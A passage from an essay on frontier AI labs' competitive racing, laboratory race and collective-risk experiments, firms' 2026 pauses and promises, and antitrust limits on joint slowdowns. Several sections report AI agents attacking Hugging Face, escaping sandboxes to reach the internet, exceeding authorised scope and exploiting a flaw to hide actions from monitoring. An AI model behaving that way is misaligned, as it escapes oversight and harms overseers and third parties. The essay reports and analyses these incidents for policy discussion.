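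Sacks proposed a test of the leading firms' motives. If they slowed down on their own, they would earn goodwill, and if they did not, he would conclude that they only wanted to capture the regulators. But a firm that sincerely wanted relief from competition might also refuse to go first, even in the duopoly that Sacks describes, because it would still have one rival to fear. Refusal would be better evidence of the firms' motives if the slowdown were temporary, required little sacrifice, and could be verified by both.

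The details of the rules a firm supports are better evidence of what it wants. A firm that wants relief from competition with its main rivals can accept limits that apply only to the most advanced systems and spare companies far behind. A firm that wants protection will prefer fixed costs that small companies cannot afford, or a freeze that preserves its lead. The evidence is less clear once trailing companies get close to the frontier, because anyone worried about safety would then want to restrain them too.

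How firms use the money they save would also be revealing. A slower pace could benefit safety research even if its budget stayed the same, as in Gan's model. A firm that cut its safety research during a slowdown would be much harder to defend. So would firms that used their talks to raise prices or divide up customers, since neither would help prevent a catastrophe.

Past behaviour offers a little evidence. Amodei asked the Senate for testing and auditing of AI models in 2023, when Anthropic's revenue was about 1 per cent of what it became two years later. So he asked for rules before his firm had such a large market position to protect, although it was already better funded than most start-ups.

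A policy that reduces the danger may also protect the leading firms, so the critics' fears could be justified even if the motive is sincere. Dziuda told UChicago News that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they could afford to work on both safety and new capabilities. Bedoya fears that kind of concentrated market. Dziuda and her co-authors also see merit in a cautious AI project with public backing, which could encourage private firms to take more care. Critics would have good reason to suspect a leading firm that welcomed limits on new entrants but fought a public competitor.

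## Where the views part, and what experiments show

The four explanations differ on whether a firm would keep racing if its rivals stopped, whether it responds mainly to the danger or to what its rivals do, whether it can make a binding promise, and whether firms will hold back unless somebody outside the industry makes them.

| View | Would a firm race if its rivals stopped? | What moves it most? | Can it bind itself? | Does restraint need an outside enforcer? |
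|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms bear too little of the risk | Yes, while the prize outweighs its own possible loss | The prize, and its own share of the loss | No, because breaking the promise will pay | Yes |
| Firms lack assurance | No | What it expects its rivals to do | Yes, if rivals can check | No, an inspector is enough |
| The least cautious firm sets the pace | The boldest would, the others would not | The pace of the boldest firm | A cautious firm can, with little effect | Yes, to restrain the boldest |
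| Markets reward safety | Only as fast as customers and courts allow | Lost customers and lawsuits | Yes, because its reputation is at stake | No, beyond ordinary courts and insurers |

Few writers hold any of these views in pure form. In Gan's account, for example, each lab counts only its own losses, yet all the labs would gain from a common rule.

Most of the evidence on promises and enforcement comes from the AI firms' record and from older industries such as banking and aviation. Researchers have used laboratory games to study the other two questions: whether people race against a rival who holds back, and whether danger or rivalry influences them more.

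### A race with private risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. Unsafe development also paid 1.4 more units of the game's money per round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

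Unsafe moves raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. A player who chose unsafe development in every round faced the maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game, and one who chose it in half the rounds faced half that risk. The setback could strike only a player who won or tied, and it never harmed the rival, so the danger was private rather than shared.

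Players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. These averages and the main regressions cover 338 people. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but the data did not support it. They added the 10 per cent version later. Players in that version took significantly more risks in a simple comparison, but not in the regressions, which cover choices from the second round on.

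Players' taste for risk did not seem to matter either. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Their picks did not predict how often they chose unsafe development.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one, depending on the statistical model. An increase of that size would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 to 70 per cent. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is clearest after a round in which both players were safe, and even then it is statistically significant only if the analysis accounts for each player's opening move.

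Both findings are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their registered predictions had failed. In the kind of analysis they had planned, the effect of the rival's move is about half as large, and both effects narrowly miss statistical significance. The researchers also warn that these are associations, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

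The rules of the game may explain why the level of danger mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also plays safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who makes one unsafe move wins by half a step. Even in the 90 per cent version, that move carries only a 10 per cent risk, so the player can expect about 99 units, compared with 109 in the 10 per cent version. Both figures are well above 59 because the whole prize goes to whoever leads by any margin. In a real market, an AI firm that came a close second would probably keep many of its customers.

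The rules also gave players who fell behind a reason other than fear to take risks. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could safely collect the extra 1.4 units a round. A firm in second place would not be safe from a disaster that ruins everyone.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the two-player game with seven AI language models in place of people. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. In the models they tested with different instructions, describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very unwilling, raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points.

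These results show that players with identical incentives can behave very differently, but the results are poor evidence of how company executives behave. When Pham and colleagues examined one small model closely, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. A model may therefore make a sensible-looking series of moves with little understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and note that the game leaves out regulation, communication and harm to others.

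Pham and colleagues also grouped the human players by behavior, though they describe the grouping as noisy. About half typically opened with an unsafe move and then tended to copy their rival. Copying fits the view that firms would hold back if their rivals did. But players made the opening move before they had anything to copy, and they could have chosen it because they wanted the prize or because they feared the rival would grab it. The game cannot separate these motives because no player chose after seeing a rival stop for good.

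### Danger that everyone shares

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, studied a game with a shared danger and no prize for being ahead. They gave each of six students €40 and ten rounds in which to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing it all. An equal share of the target was €20 per player, half of the starting €40.

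| Chance of losing everything if the group missed the target | What a player who paid nothing could then expect to keep | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 per cent, players did better by keeping their money and taking the chance. At 50 per cent, they did equally well on average whether they paid or not. Groups clearly gained by reaching the target only when the risk was 90 per cent, and even then half of them missed it. Higher risk made players more willing to pay, but not enough for groups to reach the target reliably.

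The level of danger had a much clearer effect in Milinski's game than in the technology race. A plausible reason is that the technology race offered a prize for getting ahead, while Milinski's players could gain only by letting others pay. But the two games differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. AI firms face both a shared danger and a prize, and no experiment described here combines them.

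*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment with a game of this kind. Groups did better when players could share their feelings and expectations, but the messages had no effect on genuine free riders.

### Why an unknown danger point matters

Milinski's groups knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people do not know. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Each chip bought paid every member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The players first proposed a target and pledged an amount, neither binding, and then all bought their chips at the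 same time.

Eight of ten groups avoided the loss when they knew the danger point. Barrett and Dannenberg told ten other groups only that it lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely, and that a spinning wheel would choose it afterwards. All ten suffered the loss, and they bought 77 chips on average, compared with 151 in the groups that knew the danger point. In a third set of ten groups, players knew the danger point but not the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, and all ten groups avoided the loss.

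The price of a chip explains the difference. Suppose everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips, and the other nine players have bought 135. The tenth player's fifteenth chip costs €1 and saves that player €15. The game is a coordination problem like the stag hunt, because a player gains nothing by buying less than an equal share when the others buy theirs, or by buying chips when nobody else does.

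If the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no single chip is decisive. Each chip after the hundredth cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Every chip also pays each player €0.05, so the buyer gets back €0.20 for €1. The ten players together get back €2, so they would do best to buy all 200 chips, but each does better by leaving the expensive ones to the others. The uncertainty makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, even though the disaster is just as bad and the average danger point is still 150.

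A narrower range makes each chip more valuable. Two years later, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* that groups would succeed if the range was narrow enough and fail otherwise. The table shows their results, as reported in Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), beside the value of a chip under the rules above.

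| Where the danger point could be | What a €1 chip in that range is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the deciding chip | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Every group failed when a chip cost more than it was worth to its buyer. Most groups failed even in the narrowest range, where buying was in a player's own interest.

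These players each made one decision without seeing what the others did. Hurlstone and colleagues instead let groups of six play over ten rounds and watch each other's payments. Missing the target cost players 90 per cent of their remaining money. When everyone knew that the target was $120, nine of ten groups reached it. When it could be anywhere between $0 and $240, only three groups reached $120. Ten other groups learned halfway through that the target lay between $108 and $132, and seven of them reached $120. With so few groups, the rise from three to seven could be chance. Only two of those last ten groups paid the $132 needed to guarantee safety, though split equally it would have cost each player just $2 more than $120 did.

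The groups that never learned more about the danger point cooperated more than their failure rate suggests, paying $101 on average. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that $107 would have been best for the players jointly, while pure self-interest would have produced only $11. People who can watch each other can therefore still cooperate when the danger point is unknown. But the range of possible danger points was so wide that even the jointly best payment would have left them with a 56 per cent chance of disaster.

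### Racing towards a line nobody can see

AI developers do not know which level of capability would cause catastrophe, or whether any single level would. Suppose five firms, each worth $1 trillion, believe that the danger point is equally likely to be at any of the next 100 steps of development. The first step then has a 1 per cent chance of ruining all five, so the expected loss is $10 billion for the firm that takes it and $50 billion for the five together. A firm that would earn $20 billion from the step will take it, and the others have the same reason to follow.

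If all five firms knew that disaster lay exactly at step 50, they might still race through the first 49 steps, but none would take the 50th, because it would cost the firm its whole value. Better evidence about where the danger begins could therefore restrain firms more than better evidence about how terrible a catastrophe would be, but it would have to be very precise. Barrett told Climate Central that countries have an incentive to do too little unless uncertainty about the climate threshold is close to zero, which he thought impossible. Firms may find their threshold even harder to locate, since climate scientists at least have a physical system to measure and a long record of its past behaviour.

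Five firms are easier to monitor than all the world's countries. But even the watchful firms in *Racing to Ruin* stop only when the risk of continuing outweighs the profit. In the example, the risk doesn't outweigh the profit, so the firms would first have to agree on a limit that none of them would choose alone.

Barrett and Dannenberg's players also pledged how many chips they would buy, and an unknown danger point made those pledges much less reliable. When players knew the danger point, 98 per cent of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they did not know it, they pledged slightly more, about 16 chips each instead of 15, but bought fewer than eight. Most broke their pledges, although everyone would have been better off if all had kept them.

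Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators should rely less on fear of the threshold and more on penalties that are certain. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so each country gained by joining as long as the others joined. A penalty could likewise hold AI firms to an agreed limit even if nobody knew whether the limit was in the right place. The firm in the example expects a net gain of $10 billion from its next step, so it would not take the step if it were certain to be fined more than that. Somebody would have to detect the step and collect the fine.

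## Whether AI firms have kept promises to slow down

No authority fines an AI firm for taking its next step too soon. AI firms set most of the existing limits themselves and can change them, so rivals and the public must judge how much to trust the firms to keep them.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why it is hard to make a believable promise. He noticed that textbooks list the right to be sued among a company's legal privileges. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company that no court could force to repay. Most AI firms' safety promises can't be enforced in this way. If a firm announces a pause and resumes early, its rivals have no claim for damages.

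Schelling thought that people who expect to keep dealing with each other could often make agreements work without courts, because cheating once would lose them many later bargains. He also suggested splitting a large promise into small ones. For example, a homeowner who distrusts a builder can pay for one room at a time. AI firms could likewise slow down for a month and extend the slowdown only if their rivals had also slowed down.

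### How soon rivals notice

In the earlier example with a 5 per cent chance of doom, a firm gets 0.50 from racing alone (T), 0 if both firms hold back (R) and −0.45 if both race (P). Two firms that face this choice only once will both race. If they face it repeatedly, each can threaten to race forever once it catches the other racing.

Whether the threat works depends on how much a firm cares about the future. Its discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth to it now. A firm that cheats collects T until its rival notices, and P in every period after that. It does at least as well by keeping its word if

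δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

where k is the number of periods before the rival notices. The right side compares what a cheat gains in each hidden period with how far its payoff falls once the rival retaliates. Here it is 0.50/0.95, or 0.53. If cheating comes to light after one period, a δ of 0.53 is enough, and almost any solvent firm is that patient. If it stays hidden for three periods, δ must be at least 0.81, and for twelve periods it must be 0.95.

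A firm can fail this test even if it is patient about money. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-four chance in each period that somebody will win the race for good, after which it would have nothing to protect. Its discount factor, δ, can then be no higher than 0.75. At that value, it would keep its word if its rival noticed cheating after one period, but not if the rival took three.

The test does not account for a catastrophe ending the game. If each period of racing carries a 5 per cent chance of ending it, a catastrophe may cut the punishment short, which weakens the threat. The δ needed when racing stays hidden for three periods then rises from 0.81 to 0.85. But if each firm also earns 1 a period from ordinary business while it survives, racing puts those earnings at risk, and the δ needed falls to 0.75.

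### Promises with conditions

OpenAI made an unusually strong promise in its 2018 charter. Because it worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions, it said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

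But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough to AGI, and careful enough, to deserve help, so nobody else can easily show that it has broken the promise. Amodei's forecast at Davos of perhaps one or two years is close to the charter's example, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have kept competing. By November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said it backed a competitive ecosystem rather than a race with a single winner, a different ideal from joining whichever careful firm is ahead.

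In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out what safeguards its riskiest models need. It added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In a repeated game, this clause could deter a rival from skipping safeguards, since the rival knows that OpenAI may loosen its own in response. It would not deter a developer that sees little danger and does not mind if others race, and that developer's release could lead OpenAI to loosen its rules too.

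In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards were not ready for them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy in force since 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the firms with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

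Anthropic openly withdrew its promise, which is not quite the same as breaking it. But the withdrawal is still an example of the commitment problem, because by 2026 the firm faced stronger competitors than in 2023 and had more to lose by keeping the promise.

Anthropic returned to the subject in June 2026 with *When AI builds itself*, a paper on AI systems that develop their own successors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the paper argued that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. Anthropic favoured a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries would "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI took a different position in a report that week, saying that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company,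 or special interest group" and that democratic governments must set the rules (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

A conditional promise is reasonable in a stag hunt, but it requires nothing of the firm that makes it until somebody meets the condition. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, calls Anthropic's June offer a pledge that "never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse.

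### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026 without promising to. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and expanded its monitoring. It announced this on 18 August, when its largest planned training run was still on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety.

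OpenAI slowed down partly because of the attack and partly because internal tests suggested that Astra, its next model, might be approaching the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical. According to a Guardian report, relayed in Russian by The Insider, OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun or when it would return to its normal pace. OpenAI says it restarted the large training run on 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

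Anthropic, which had disclosed escapes of its own, also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to break out of their own test environments, and the agents found ways to move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw they found was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.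 The pause therefore allowed some safety work, although OpenAI had good commercial reasons to do that work anyway.

While training was paused, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI later said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". If OpenAI was three months ahead of a rival that kept working at full speed, the 11-day pause would have used up about an eighth of its lead. Shelving a finished model probably cost more, because OpenAI had already paid to train it.

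These episodes show that a leading firm can stop for days or weeks without losing its place in the market. They are weaker evidence that it would stop to protect the public, because OpenAI had its own reasons to fear another escape. Each halt ended when OpenAI judged its defences good enough, and no rival had agreed to wait.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons why firms should develop AI more slowly. He thought progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also convinced him that a more capable swarm of equally out-of-control agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of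 dollars.

He had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act for themselves, so he compared testing them for such dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, he thought, could teach researchers a great deal. Even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. (In Gan's model, a common rule that delayed the end of the dangerous period by at most a year would cut the risk from 75 to 47 per cent.)

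Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each leading firm gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents.
- Firms in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He noted that some of this would need government support or, as Holland & Knight point out, a waiver of competition law.
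- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to only one step on the list, the evaluators. That step makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not slow anyone down. According to the essay, pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Altman had already told his staff that OpenAI might seek a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that consensus could be hard to reach. Altman now publicly agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*), but President Trump rejected a slowdown.

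People could support the essay without supporting every step in it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that Musk's reply, "Dario is right", named no policy. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities might reduce misuse, but it would not stop a firm from racing in private, the kind of cheating that rivals take longest to notice.

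Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because the firms want to protect their intellectual property. Even with limited access, evaluators have found things that a company might prefer to keep quiet. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported in October that their pilot review at OpenAI had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

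After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Because the comparison covers a full year, it cannot show whether Anthropic slowed down after September.

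### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

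UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were making the same move. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. It looks smaller beside METR's estimate. A firm that made no progress for six weeks and worked at double last year's pace for the other 46 weeks of the year would still make about 77 per cent more progress than it did last year.

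Earlier in the year, Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for longer, from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders can't check the latest delay, because they never saw the original date for pretraining and won't see when it begins.

One piece of outside evidence supports the claim of a delay. The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public in November, said the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month. Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus, so even Tech Trenches believes something changed. Schelling's condition holds here, but only for a decision the company had already made, because the prospectus did not oblige it to delay again.

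The sale is also a rough test of whether investors punish restraint. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to its business and still raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a first sale of shares, though it might have raised more without the warning. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, but this may not have been a reward for caution. An index provider was adding the company to its lists that day, which forced some funds to buy, and the shares were recovering from a fall the week before.

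### Whether rivals used the gap

Rival firms kept releasing models rather than waiting for each other. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay and during OpenAI's pause. It released two more models on 9 November, shortly before its shares began trading. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile commentary on Amodei's plans, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

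None of this proves that anyone sped up because a competitor had stopped. Firms spend months preparing a model, so most of these releases were probably under way before the pauses began. It would be better to know when rivals started new training runs and how much computing power they gave them, but firms seldom publish either. In Gan's main case, rivals do not change their pace when one lab slows down slightly. In that case, a lab that paused briefly would lose some of its lead without provoking a faster race or persuading anyone to follow.

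OpenAI complained about the same lack of information on 30 November, hours after Amodei's announcement. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with stronger safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

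OpenAI decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. If every leading firm did this honestly, each would learn sooner when another was pulling ahead, which would shorten the delay represented by k in the repeated-game test. So far only OpenAI has offered to do this, and its figures would be self-reported.

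### Waiting periods and the White House accord

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents such steps as a first attempt to follow rules that he wants Congress to impose on every leading firm. His proposed law would lengthen the waiting period to between 60 and 90 days, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*.

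The gap between 14 days and 60 gives some idea of how much caution Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone without falling too far behind. If capability research stopped completely during the wait, a firm that releases a new generation of models every six months would lose about 8 per cent of each cycle to a 14-day wait, and a third or more to a wait of 60 days or longer. A law would impose the same delay on the firm's American rivals.

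The closest thing to a joint promise so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Officials and company representatives met on 3 December to put dates on it. CNA (2026) lists what the White House said they had agreed:

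| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance with the accord |

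Outsiders will at least be able to see whether each company hires an auditor on time, whereas they have no similar way to check whether OpenAI is following its charter. The controls could also prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face. But a company could meet every deadline while developing as fast as it liked. The accord therefore does not slow the race in Gan's model, where each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. He finds that even a voluntary pledge to move at a common pace would not hold, because every lab would gain by breaking it.

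Auditors could eventually make a pledge to slow down easier to keep by exposing cheating sooner. They would have to report to rivals or a regulator as well as to the company that pays them, and the firms would first have to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI.

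## Whether competition law blocks an agreement to slow down

Rival firms have to agree on a limit on speed before auditors can check it, and in the United States that agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, has forbidden agreements "in restraint of trade" since 1890. Almost every contract restrains someone's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints.

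Courts condemn some agreements "per se", such as those to fix prices or reduce output, without considering their effects or the firms' reasons for making them. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake half as many loaves, they break the law even if they can show that residents would be better off eating less bread. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. That test would apply to two bakeries that shared an oven neither could afford alone.

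AI firms that agreed to train smaller models or release them later would limit what customers can buy, much as the bakeries did. Holland & Knight think a safety justification probably wouldn't save the agreement if a court classed it as a bare restriction on output. They expect a court to treat an agreement to fund safety research jointly very differently, provided that each firm still chose its own timetable.

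Customers harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their loss, and a court can make any one of the firms pay the whole sum. Suppose 50 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a slowdown makes the service 5 per cent less valuable to them. Their combined loss would be $600 million a year, so the firms could owe $1.8 billion for each year of the slowdown.

### Engineers who said that competition was dangerous

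The Supreme Court considered a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which stopped clients from comparing prices. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would bid too low and then skimp on the work, endangering the public.

The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether competition had that effect. Under the rule of reason, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote, defendants may argue about how an agreement affects competition, but not that competition itself is harmful, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Act. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people if their makers cut corners, so he thought an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute, and that an industry that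 wanted one should ask Congress.

AI firms that defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing makes them reckless would be repeating the engineers' argument. They might do better to argue that a common safety standard improves the market, because customers who can't judge an AI system's safety would buy more if they trusted it. The Court left room for professional rules that promote competition. But this argument works best for accidents that harm customers. Most victims of a catastrophe would not be the firm's customers, and protecting them does not promote competition in the market for AI.

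A court could distinguish the two cases because the engineers' ban protected their fees and covered simple projects as well as dangerous ones, whereas AI firms might limit only their riskiest training runs. But later law offers little support for that argument. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The Court held the boycott illegal outright, although it was willing to assume that the higher fees had improved the defence those clients received.

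### Carmakers accused of delaying pollution controls

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had worked together on pollution controls since the 1950s and shared their patents without charge. The government alleged that they had also agreed that none of them would install the controls before the others.

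The complaint alleged that the companies put off installing a device that captured engine fumes until the 1963 models in every state except California, although they could have fitted it a year earlier. It also alleged that in 1964 they agreed to tell California that exhaust controls were impossible before the 1967 models. The companies fitted the controls to the 1966 models after the state approved devices made by other companies.

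The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on whether they had broken the law. The settlement barred them from agreeing on when to install pollution controls. The case is still a useful guide to what officials will challenge and a warning about cooperation in the name of public health.

Carmakers benefited from delaying pollution controls because the controls cost money and car buyers gained little from cleaning everybody's air. If one company had adopted them early, regulators would also have learned that the controls were practical and could have required them of every company. AI firms would be delaying the dangerous part of their work rather than the remedy, which makes their case more sympathetic. But a joint timetable could easily extend to safeguards. If the leading firms agreed on how much testing was feasible, none would make the others look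 lax by doing more. An agreement that sets a minimum and leaves every firm free to exceed it would reduce this risk.

European law raises a similar problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The treaty does allow a restrictive agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, if it is indispensable, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit and leaves enough competition. AI firms could try to meet those conditions, but an agreement to slow down would delay their products, and the EU regulation on joint research counts a quicker launch as a benefit to consumers (quoted in Felstead,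 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

### What protection firms have now

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts judge research ventures under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the authorities can be made to pay only its customers' actual losses, which in the earlier example would be $600 million instead of $1.8 billion. The protection generally does not cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture. Labs could therefore use the Act for a shared safety-testing project, but probably not for a promise to do less capability research.

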